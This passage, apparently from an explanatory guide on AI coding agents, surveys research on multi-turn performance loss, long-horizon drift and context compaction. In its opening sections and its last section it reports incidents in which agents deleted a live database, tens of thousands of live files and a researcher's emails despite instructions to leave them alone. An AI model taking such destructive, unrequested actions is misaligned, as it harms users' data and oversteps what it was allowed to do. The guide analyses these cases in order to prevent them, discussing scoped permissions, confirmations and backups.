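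Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers began rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

In September 2026, a developer reported a similar loss on Reddit. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had explicitly told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last required the agent to rebuild a mirror, a test copy of the project.

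The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location, in this case the live files. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the agent wrote its own cleanup script because the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror. The new script's safeguard for linked folders protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them. In 103 seconds, the script deleted 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live. The developer has since deleted his post, and the published reports are all based on his account.

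A clearer request would hardly have helped him. "Leave the originals alone" is already clear, and there is no evidence in the reports that the agent had lost the instruction from its context, as apparently happened when another agent deleted a researcher's emails. The agent even tried to follow the instruction, but it misunderstood the computer and treated everything it could reach through the mirror as part of the mirror.

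The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when it treated a volume it was about to delete as part of staging. Crane hasn't published the exact wording of his request, so it is hard to judge how clear it was. But he hadn't asked for any deletion, and few people would think to add "don't delete the live database" to a routine task on a test system. Both agents could have checked their assumptions first, by looking up which environment used the volume or listing where the junctions led.

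In both cases the agent also had more permissions than its task required. Changing web addresses doesn't require permission to delete a database, and copying live files requires only permission to read them. With narrower permissions, the same wrong assumption could have produced only an error message.

Some deletions are ordinary bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes Claude testing a script that was supposed to refuse to delete a user's home folder. The script correctly refused, but the test's cleanup step then deleted the folder because it reused the variable that held the folder's name.

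### Limiting the damage from a wrong reading

Scoped permissions limit what an agent can do even when it has misunderstood the task. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to one project or one environment, but admitted that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Crane had wanted a token restricted to a single job, such as managing web addresses. None of the three kinds Abdelwahab lists can be restricted that way, although Railway does offer finer permissions for outside apps.

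A person asked to confirm an action can catch the agent's mistake only if the message includes the fact that the agent got wrong. If the agent had asked Crane, "May I delete this staging volume?", he might well have said yes. The message would have needed to show, from Railway's own records, that the live system was using the volume. For the mirror, a list of what the script was about to delete would have shown more than 55,000 files instead of about 7,300. Crane also wants a form of approval that an agent can't complete itself, such as a reply by text message.

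Delaying a deletion gives people a chance to notice and undo a mistake that nobody caught beforehand. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used erased them immediately. According to Abdelwahab, both now allow a deletion to be undone within 48 hours.

A backup protects against a destructive command only if the same command can't delete the backup too. PocketOS's recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, though Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters. The developer with the mirror had a Git repository, which normally lets a programmer restore earlier versions of a file. But it was on the same computer, and the script deleted the stored versions along with the files. Git could still list thousands of filenames but not restore their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos*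 (2026) notes that a repository kept in the same place as the work is not an independent backup. A copy on another server would have saved most of the developer's work, if the agent didn't also have permission to delete that copy.

A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo a data leak or a letter sent to the wrong customer. For those mistakes, the limit has to be in place beforehand. Such limits can apply to the programs that models write as well as to the agents themselves. If the shopkeeper's server allows the upload function to write only inside the uploads folder, a file named `../shop.py` can't overwrite her program, even though the function never checks the name.

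## Why do models do worse when the same request arrives over several turns?

The shopkeeper could try to fix her mailing list by sending a second message that says she wants only people who ordered once. Many people use coding assistants this way, starting with a rough request and adding details as they go. Models do much worse when details arrive like this than when they get the complete request at once, even though they have the same information by the end. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce measured this drop in performance in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The 2025 paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, an AI conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

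### Splitting a complete request

The researchers took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks for six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising about twenty documents. They used GPT-4o to help split each instruction into short, casual messages. One database instruction was to list the names of stores with more products than the average store. In the split version, the user first asks only for large stores, then explains in later messages that size means the number of products, that "large" means above the average, and that the answer should contain only names.

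The first piece always gives the general aim, and the others can come in any order. To check that the pieces still held all the necessary information, the researchers gave them to a model all at once, both in order and shuffled. They dropped an instruction if the model's score in either test was below 80% of the original score, and reviewed the rest by hand.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the request and chose which to reveal next, so it could answer a question if one of the pieces contained the answer. It was prompted to be lazy and brief, to reveal at most one piece per message and to ask no questions. It rarely objected when the model under test guessed wrong. That model was not told that more details were coming.

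A conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user ran out of pieces of the request, and the model's best attempt counted. This scoring favours the split conversations, because the model can make several attempts instead of the single one allowed for a complete request.

### Five ways to deliver the same information

The study compared five conditions. The scores below are averages over the four tasks with right or wrong answers (code, database queries, tool calls and maths).

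| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces in one message, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split | One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | A split conversation, then a final message with all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Repetition | One new piece per message, plus all the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

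The small difference between the full and concatenated scores comes from rewording the instruction. The split condition uses the same pieces as the concatenated one, so the further loss of more than 30 points comes from spreading them over several turns.

A recap contains everything in the concatenated message, but it comes after the model has already replied several times. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with a recap than with the concatenated message, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. The earlier conversation therefore lowers scores even when the last message contains the complete request.

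To test whether reminders alone would fix the problem, the researchers repeated what the user had already said. This recovered 31% of the lost performance for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, while a recap after the user's last message recovered about half for both. The recap may have worked better because it also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. The researchers consider the recap unrealistic because software can't predict which message will be the user's last, but a user who notices a wrong answer can write a recap herself.

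### Losses in code and database queries

The main experiment covered 15 models from eight developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs per instruction and condition. Scores were 39% lower on average in the split condition than in the full condition, and fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The table shows the models' average score on each task.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
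| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Tool calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

For code, nearly a third of the loss appears in the concatenated condition, so that part comes from the rewording. The split itself hurt performance far more on database queries than on code. Strong models also did worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 97% to 44% on database queries and GPT-4.1 from 97% to 73% on code. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

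Most of these conversations fit easily in any model's context window, so the loss in performance has a different cause from the problems of long agent histories. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even splitting an instruction into two messages caused a large loss.

Models do no worse over several turns if they can handle each piece separately. When the user supplied a German document for translation two sentences at a time, neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. Programming is different because a new requirement can change an entire program, while a new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones.

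### Less able or less consistent?

An average can fall because a model fails certain problems every time or because it fails many problems some of the time. To separate the two, the study defines two measures for each instruction. If S is the set of scores from repeated runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, then aptitude A and unreliability U are

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

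Aptitude is the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The paper illustrates them with ten problems, each attempted ten times:

| Results on the ten problems | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full: nine always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split, first case: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split, second case: nine solved in 6 or 7 runs out of 10, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

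The average falls from 90 to 60 in both cases where the request is split. In the first, the model can no longer solve three of the problems. In the second, it can still solve the same nine, but nobody can predict whether a given attempt at one of them will succeed.

The real results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, and a good run and a bad run of the same split instruction typically differed by about 50 points. Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 to 3 on complete requests. On split requests, where a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, unreliability stayed at about 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

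"Aptitude" is a generous measure for tasks that a model either passes or fails, because a model that solves a problem in two runs out of ten still gets an aptitude of 100 for it. If its success rate drops from ten out of ten to two out of ten, its aptitude stays at 100 and only its unreliability rises. The small fall in aptitude can therefore hide frequent failures, as a high pass@k can.

### How a first guess survives a correction

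The researchers attribute the losses partly to models answering before they have enough information. On the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns. The average rose steadily with later first attempts, reaching 64.4 for those in the last fifth. The researchers could not make this comparison on the other four tasks because models usually answered straight away.

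This difference probably overstates the benefit of waiting. The researchers did not control when the models answered, and models may answer early more often on some kinds of problem than on others. The counting may also be biased. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the researchers measured timing against the actual length of each conversation, every correct first attempt would automatically have been counted in the last group.

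An invented example shows how an early answer could do lasting damage. The shopkeeper asks for a function that lists the customers in her orders, and the model assumes that she wants each customer once:

```python
def customers(orders):
    return list(set(orders))
```

In her second message, she asks for the customers in the order in which they first bought something. The model changes how it removes the duplicates:

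```python
def customers(orders):
    unique = list(dict.fromkeys(orders))
    return unique
```

In her third message, she explains that she wants only people who ordered exactly once. The model adds a condition to the program it already has:

```python
def customers(orders):
    unique = list(dict.fromkeys(orders))
    return [c for c in unique if unique.count(c) == 1]
```

The last line contains the correction, but it has no effect because the program has already removed the duplicates, and every customer occurs once in `unique`. For `[1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]`, the program still returns `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. Counting in `orders` would give `[1, 3, 5]`. A model that received all three messages at once would have had no earlier program to patch, and would have been more likely to count the orders first.

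Answer lengths in the study suggest that models do build on their earlier attempts in this way. For code, database queries and summaries, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to a complete request, but later attempts kept growing. Even correct programs were 27% longer in split conversations than in answers to complete requests, and correct database queries were 14% longer. Code left over from abandoned assumptions would explain the extra length, though the researchers did not trace individual assumptions.

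Longer replies also went with lower scores. The researchers sorted the ten runs of each instruction by how much the model wrote per turn. For code, the runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 and those with the longest averaged 42.5. For database queries, the averages were 43.8 and 31.3. This is better evidence than the timing of first attempts, because it compares the same model on the same instruction. The researchers suggest that scores fall because longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model may later treat as part of the user's request. Tool calls were an exception, as the runs with the shortest replies scored lowest.

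Models may also neglect what the user says in the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to the newest documents and 13% were to documents from the first turn, but only 8% were to documents from the second turn and 8% to documents from the third.

### The intent-mismatch account

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a different explanation. It argues that answering early is a reasonable habit for a model trained to be helpful, and that problems start when the user and the model understand a message differently. If the model guesses wrong and the user only adds another detail, she may mean "that's not it", while the model takes her silence about the guess as approval.

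They separate the chance of a response R, given the conversation C, into two parts:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

A model has to infer the user's intention from the conversation and then respond to that intention. Suppose that it solves a clear request 90% of the time but understands only 60% of users correctly. If a misunderstanding always leads to failure, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that making the model larger improves only its success on clear requests. When a larger model is unsure what someone means, it still falls back on what the average user would mean.

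Their remedy puts a second model, the "mediator", between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant answers without the earlier conversation. Another model derives general rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with complete requests that succeeded. One rule is to collect facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies and speculation.

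| Model | Code: full | Code: split | Code: mediator | Database: full | Database: split | Database: mediator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.2 | 51.4 | 66.9 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2 | 39.4 | 69.1 | 96.3 | 49.4 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 98.3 | 78.4 | 86.1 | 94.4 | 43.6 | 67.3 |

When tool-calling and maths tasks are included, the mediator recovered roughly 60% of the loss for each model. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.6% to 73.9%. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised the average only to 54.7%, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, to 56.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models retain the facts but fail to infer how the user wants them applied.

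### What could tell the two accounts apart

Part of the intent-mismatch argument does not fit the benchmark. Liu and colleagues say that the conversation lacks information about what the user wants, and that no amount of scaling or training can make up for it. That is true of the first few turns, but the simulated user has revealed every piece by the last one. When those pieces were concatenated into a single prompt, models scored 95% as well as they did with the original instruction. Liu and colleagues also cite a "constant" degradation of about 60% across models as evidence of a structural limit, but the models kept about 60% of their scores and lost about 40%.

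The mediator's success does not show that users' individual habits are the problem either. The benchmark has only one kind of user, so the mediator had no individual differences to learn. It mostly gathered the user's requirements into one message and discarded the assistant's replies. The concatenated condition does the same without any interpretation, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% in that condition in the original study, compared with 73.9% with the mediator. The two experiments differ in details, including the exact wording of the user's messages, but pasting those messages together looks like a strong alternative to the mediator. A better test would use people who express themselves differently and check whether rules learned from one person help less with another.

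Recaps suggest that mismatch isn't the whole explanation. A final message that contained every requirement and said the earlier answers were wrong left little room for misunderstanding, yet it recovered only about half of the loss. The other half seems to come from having the earlier conversation in the context.

The reverse test keeps the user's messages and removes the model's replies. If a model goes wrong only because it relies too heavily on its own earlier answers, this should restore most of its performance. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in September 2026 on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed almost 3,000 split conversations, replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer.

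Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, a small part of what the models had lost, but the results varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls and fell by 13 on code. They rose by about 4 points on database queries, which is within the margin of error. Earlier replies to coding requests may contain useful work as well as mistakes, so deleting a draft forces the model to reconstruct the program from scattered messages. In a smaller set of conversations, Li and colleagues padded the replacement text to the length of the original replies and found the same effect, so the shorter context did not cause the improvement.

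They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of the improvements were probably luck, since each conversation got about six tries and started from a bad result. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, only 72% changed the result in the same direction all three times.

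Neither the scattered requirements nor the model's own earlier replies fully explain the drop in performance. Restating the requirements while keeping the replies recovers only part of the loss, as does removing the replies while leaving the requirements scattered. Doing both, as in the concatenated condition, recovers nearly all of it.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) also presents evidence against the claim that training cannot solve the problem. It describes a method that teaches a model to hold back during the early turns and then answer as if it had received the complete request at once. The model learns from its own answers to complete requests, so it doesn't need a better model to learn from. The paper reports that this largely closes the gap across five models. However, its simulated user is cooperative and never withdraws a requirement, so it is unclear how well the training would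 work with people who change their minds.

### Newer models and real conversations

Newer models still lose performance, but estimates of the loss vary. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated its tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. The biggest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. In the mediator study, however, GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its code score.

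Li and colleagues found smaller losses for the newest models they tested. GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 14 points across the six tasks and Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for GPT-4o. Grok scored highest on complete requests but did not have the smallest loss, so a model's ranking on ordinary benchmarks is a poor predictor of how well it handles a conversation. These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones because Li and colleagues scored only the final answer.

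Telling a model that details may be missing makes little difference. When the original study told GPT-4o to expect this and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose by about one point. (How well models ask such questions is a separate matter.)

Evidence from real users is more limited and less alarming. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations with four models. Replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved the quality of the next answer with about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without the rest of the conversation. The study also found that errors spread from one reply to the next, which it calls "context pollution". Its results suggest that in many turns of ordinary conversation a model has little chance of losing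 track of the task, unlike in the benchmark, where every message changes the same task.

Real users can also be harder to serve than the simulated one. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* cites an experiment in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34% of the time. A recap or a mediator can't supply a requirement that the user never mentioned.

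When a conversation has gone wrong, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result. The user should read the consolidated request first, because the model may have included its own guess. If the shopkeeper's consolidated request began with "Remove the duplicate customers, then keep those who ordered once", it would carry the original mistake into the new conversation.

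## What goes wrong as an agent's history grows over hundreds of steps?

Over hundreds of tool calls, an agent can lose track of its task even if its full history still fits in the context window. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, distinguish the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can attend to. A task of 400 short steps may fill only half of the window.

### Compounding error

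The simplest model of a long task assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the result. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest task that an agent can finish with probability s:

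$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step allows tasks ten times as long.

Real agents can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. They can run tests, read error messages and repair their mistakes. If an agent repaired nine out of ten errors before they did any harm, it would complete all 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time instead of 37%. But errors are also not independent. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent decides at step 5 that "one-time customers" means a customer list without repeats. It may carry out the next 95 steps perfectly and still get everything that depends on the list wrong. The reliability p can also fall as the history grows.

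### Long inputs and earlier mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant, using a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The share of correct additions also fell over time, although adding the right number to an already wrong total counted as correct.

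To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' histories so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that models use longer inputs less well. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning". They attribute it to training, in which a model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

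Larger models largely overcame the effect of a long history, but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

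Serval (2026) tested which abilities fail first in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps with reasoning switched off. For each record, it had to raise a counter by one, add two numbers and flag any code that had appeared before. The text never filled more than 60% of the context window. In 20 runs, the counter was never wrong, and the rate of addition errors stayed roughly the same. The risk of a first error in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model missed some codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and it increasingly flagged new codes as repeats. Its recognition of codes from 5 or 40 steps back did not get worse.

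The counter was less robust than it looked. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were much less affected. In another test, Serval set the counter ten too high in one of the model's own answers, around step 100, and the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. The error could persist without any further mistake, because adding one to the last number is a sensible way to count.

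These tasks are artificial, and an 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning is far weaker than the agents people now use. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a more realistic study, in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The information the agents needed was still in the context. Most failures came from losing track of the goal and repeating useless actions.

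### Inherited goal drift

A history can also pass one model's behaviour on to another, for instance when a user switches models halfway through a task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) studied this with a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions to maximise profit, but stakeholders sent messages urging it to favour the environment. The study measured drift by how much of the agent's money was in stocks that served the wrong goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, but the newer models kept to the profit goal.

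The researchers then had the newer models take over one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted histories for ten more steps, with the original instruction in the context throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

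Some of this apparent drift came from ambiguous instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In a related test, where the goal was supposed to change partway through, several models invested new money correctly after a takeover but didn't sell the old stocks. A coding agent makes a similar mistake if it applies a correction to new code but leaves its earlier code unchanged.

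Reasoning also helped when the researchers replaced the agent's goal. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they instructed it to reduce emissions instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch without reasoning, but usually switched with it.

The size of the inherited effect is uncertain because every model in the main takeover test continued the same drifted history. The effect was also weaker in a second setting, where the agent ordered a queue of patients in a hospital emergency room. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift there after a comparable takeover. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less doubt about the right action than managing a portfolio does. If so, programming may be more like managing a portfolio in this respect.

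### What changes in long coding sessions

In *ContextEcho* (May 2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues looked for drift in 57 long donated sessions, most of them software work, with between 28 and 2,484 user turns each. They copied the history at several points and added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. They then compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that claimed no preferences after filler might choose Python after real work. A second model rated how closely each answer matched the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3.

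In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average drop was only 0.17 points, and other models used as raters disagreed about whether there was a drop. The drop was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then shrank slightly. Most of these tests used fixed-length excerpts, which could have hidden a gradual change, but the pattern was the same with uncut histories.

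The study mainly measures how models express themselves, and a model that names a favourite language can still write correct code. The results most relevant to correctness were mixed. In chat without tools, some Claude models more often broke an instruction to return a single command and nothing else. When models continued the original work with tools, they filled in the details of the next tool call more accurately when given the session's own history than when given an unrelated one. The session's history contained the file paths and error messages they needed, so a long history can help as well as mislead.

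### Mistakes that stay in the files

A mistake in a file can outlast the conversation that produced it. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent saves its wrong list as `one_time_customers.csv`. A different agent that opens the folder a week later has good reason to trust the name. It may build a discount scheme on the list without seeing the request that the first agent misread.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the effects of a long conversation. Agents built 36 programs over 196 stages in total. At each stage, an agent received its existing code and the new requirements, but none of the earlier conversation. One program searches source code, first in Python only and later in other languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the program at the start must rewrite much of it later.

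None of the 15 models got through all the stages of any program. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. It passed all the tests of the new requirements at 28.1% of stages, but at nearly half of those, something from an earlier stage didn't work. Across models, the pass rate on basic tests of each stage's new features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. Part of the fall may be because later stages are harder, but the code also got worse. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. The same happened in 53% of the human-run projects that the researchers examined.

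Agents have similar trouble with established software. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 98 development goals from seven open-source projects in sequence, building on their own results. The best overall score was 38%, compared with more than 80% on isolated tasks. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate but damaged existing ones, and early bugs spread to whatever depended on them.

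In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), 14 models extended 32 web applications through ten requests each, and a browser agent checked the application after every request. Models did worst on tests that combined a new feature with an earlier one, and runtime crashes became more frequent as requests accumulated. The agents kept both their conversation history and their files, so the study can't show which of the two caused the decline.

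### When working in stages helps

Agents can still do better with a long sequence of requests than with a single complete one. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in October 2026. The agents received the requirements all at once, in stages, or in stages with reports of what had failed. The table shows how often the finished software met every requirement without breaking what had worked before the task.

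| Model | All at once (%) | In stages (%) | In stages, with failure reports (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |

This seems to contradict the finding that models do worse when a user splits an instruction over several turns. The results probably differ because each request here added behaviour that an agent could build and test separately, and the requests came in order of dependency. In the split conversations, most messages changed the meaning of one small program. Each request here also gave the agent another round of work, which may explain part of the gain.

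Even when agents worked in stages, 11.4% of the requirements that had passed their tests and were checked again failed a later check. When a stage failed and the agent received a report of the failure, it got the whole stage right within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. When it did fix the reported fault, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases.

### Does drift keep growing?

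As mentioned earlier, drift levelled off in the experiments by Dongre and colleagues. If q_t stands for the tested model's probabilities for the next piece of text and p_t for those of the reference model, GPT-4.1, the distance between them at turn t is

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. It becomes large when the tested model assigns high probability to words that GPT-4.1 assigns low probability. If the tested model assigns two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and GPT-4.1 assigns each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37.

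To find where the divergence settles, they fitted a straight line to its change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the average change is zero at D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the stable level was about 20.4.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. But random variation around a fixed level would produce a slope of about −1 without any such force, and two of the three slopes they report for conversations without reminders are within 0.05 of that. Their data are better evidence that divergence didn't grow than that something restrained it. The conversations also lasted only about ten turns or fewer, and none involved programming. In the writing task behind these slopes, the user asked for changes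 that conflicted with the original rules, so some of the "drift" may have been the model following the latest message.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tested agents on much longer runs, in which they managed a simulated vending-machine business. Every model collapsed in some runs, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest at the time. Typically, an agent misjudged its situation and then went off on a tangent or gave up. The trigger was often a single wrong belief, as with the shopkeeper's list. For example, an agent might believe that an order had arrived when it hadn't. The collapses didn't correlate with how full the context was, and performance usually stalled well after the context had filled up. This is evidence against a sudden failure at the limit, though an agent with a full context still has a long history to cope with at every later step.

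### Reminders, fresh sessions and isolated subtasks

The value of a reminder depends on what it contains. In simulated customer-service conversations, Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns. Divergence fell by 6–12%, and another model's ratings of the replies rose by 16–27%. In the writing task, however, the estimated stable level of divergence for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

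Serval compared different kinds of reminder. When each message began with the last correct count, the model recovered from the altered counter within two steps in all 20 runs. The same reminder prevented counter errors when irrelevant text surrounded the records, whereas 15 of 20 runs without it went wrong. When the full rules appeared before each record, the model made mistakes about repeated codes within 25 steps in all eight runs. A coding agent may therefore benefit more from a short summary of its progress than from repeated instructions. That summary has to be kept accurate, though, and in Serval's experiment the test software supplied the correct count.

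Ding and colleagues restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all the models with one short exchange of about 78 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This exchange helped the models follow output formats no more than a similar one that didn't mention the assistant's identity, so almost any interruption of that form might have helped.

A fresh session removes the record of earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, but asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully solve it. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* started every stage with a fresh session, and their code still deteriorated. Orlanski and colleagues also told agents to avoid bloated code. The programs started out cleaner, but the instructions barely slowed the later decline. The share of stages that passed every test also fell by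 an average of 2.4 percentage points. If the fault is in the files, the next session needs tests of the earlier requirements as well as a clean context. Deng and colleagues found that agents lasted longer when they explored the existing code and tested their changes systematically.

An agent can keep its main history short by isolating subtasks. Albayaydh and colleagues describe Context-Folding, a design in which an agent branches off to do one part of the job and brings back only a brief summary, leaving the logs and failed attempts out of the main history. The high scores on isolated tasks in *SWE-Milestone* don't show how much this would help, because those agents also didn't have to build on their own earlier code. An agent working on a branch still changes the shared files, and its summary may omit something the next step needs.

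## Which instructions are lost when an agent summarises its own history?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, asked an agent to look through her email and suggest what to delete. The agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw that can manage messages and calendars, began deleting emails without her approval. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

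An OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta AI safety researcher's emails even though her request had ended with "don't action until I tell you to". In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she explains that the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose the instruction. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had broken it. This doesn't contradict her explanation, because her question had just repeated the rule.

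### How compaction works

In most agents, the surrounding software decides when to compact. It counts the tokens in the history H and starts when they reach a set fraction α of the context window L:

$$\ell(H) \geq \alpha L$$

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives 95% as an example of α. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 100,000 tokens, about 80% of a 128,000-token window.

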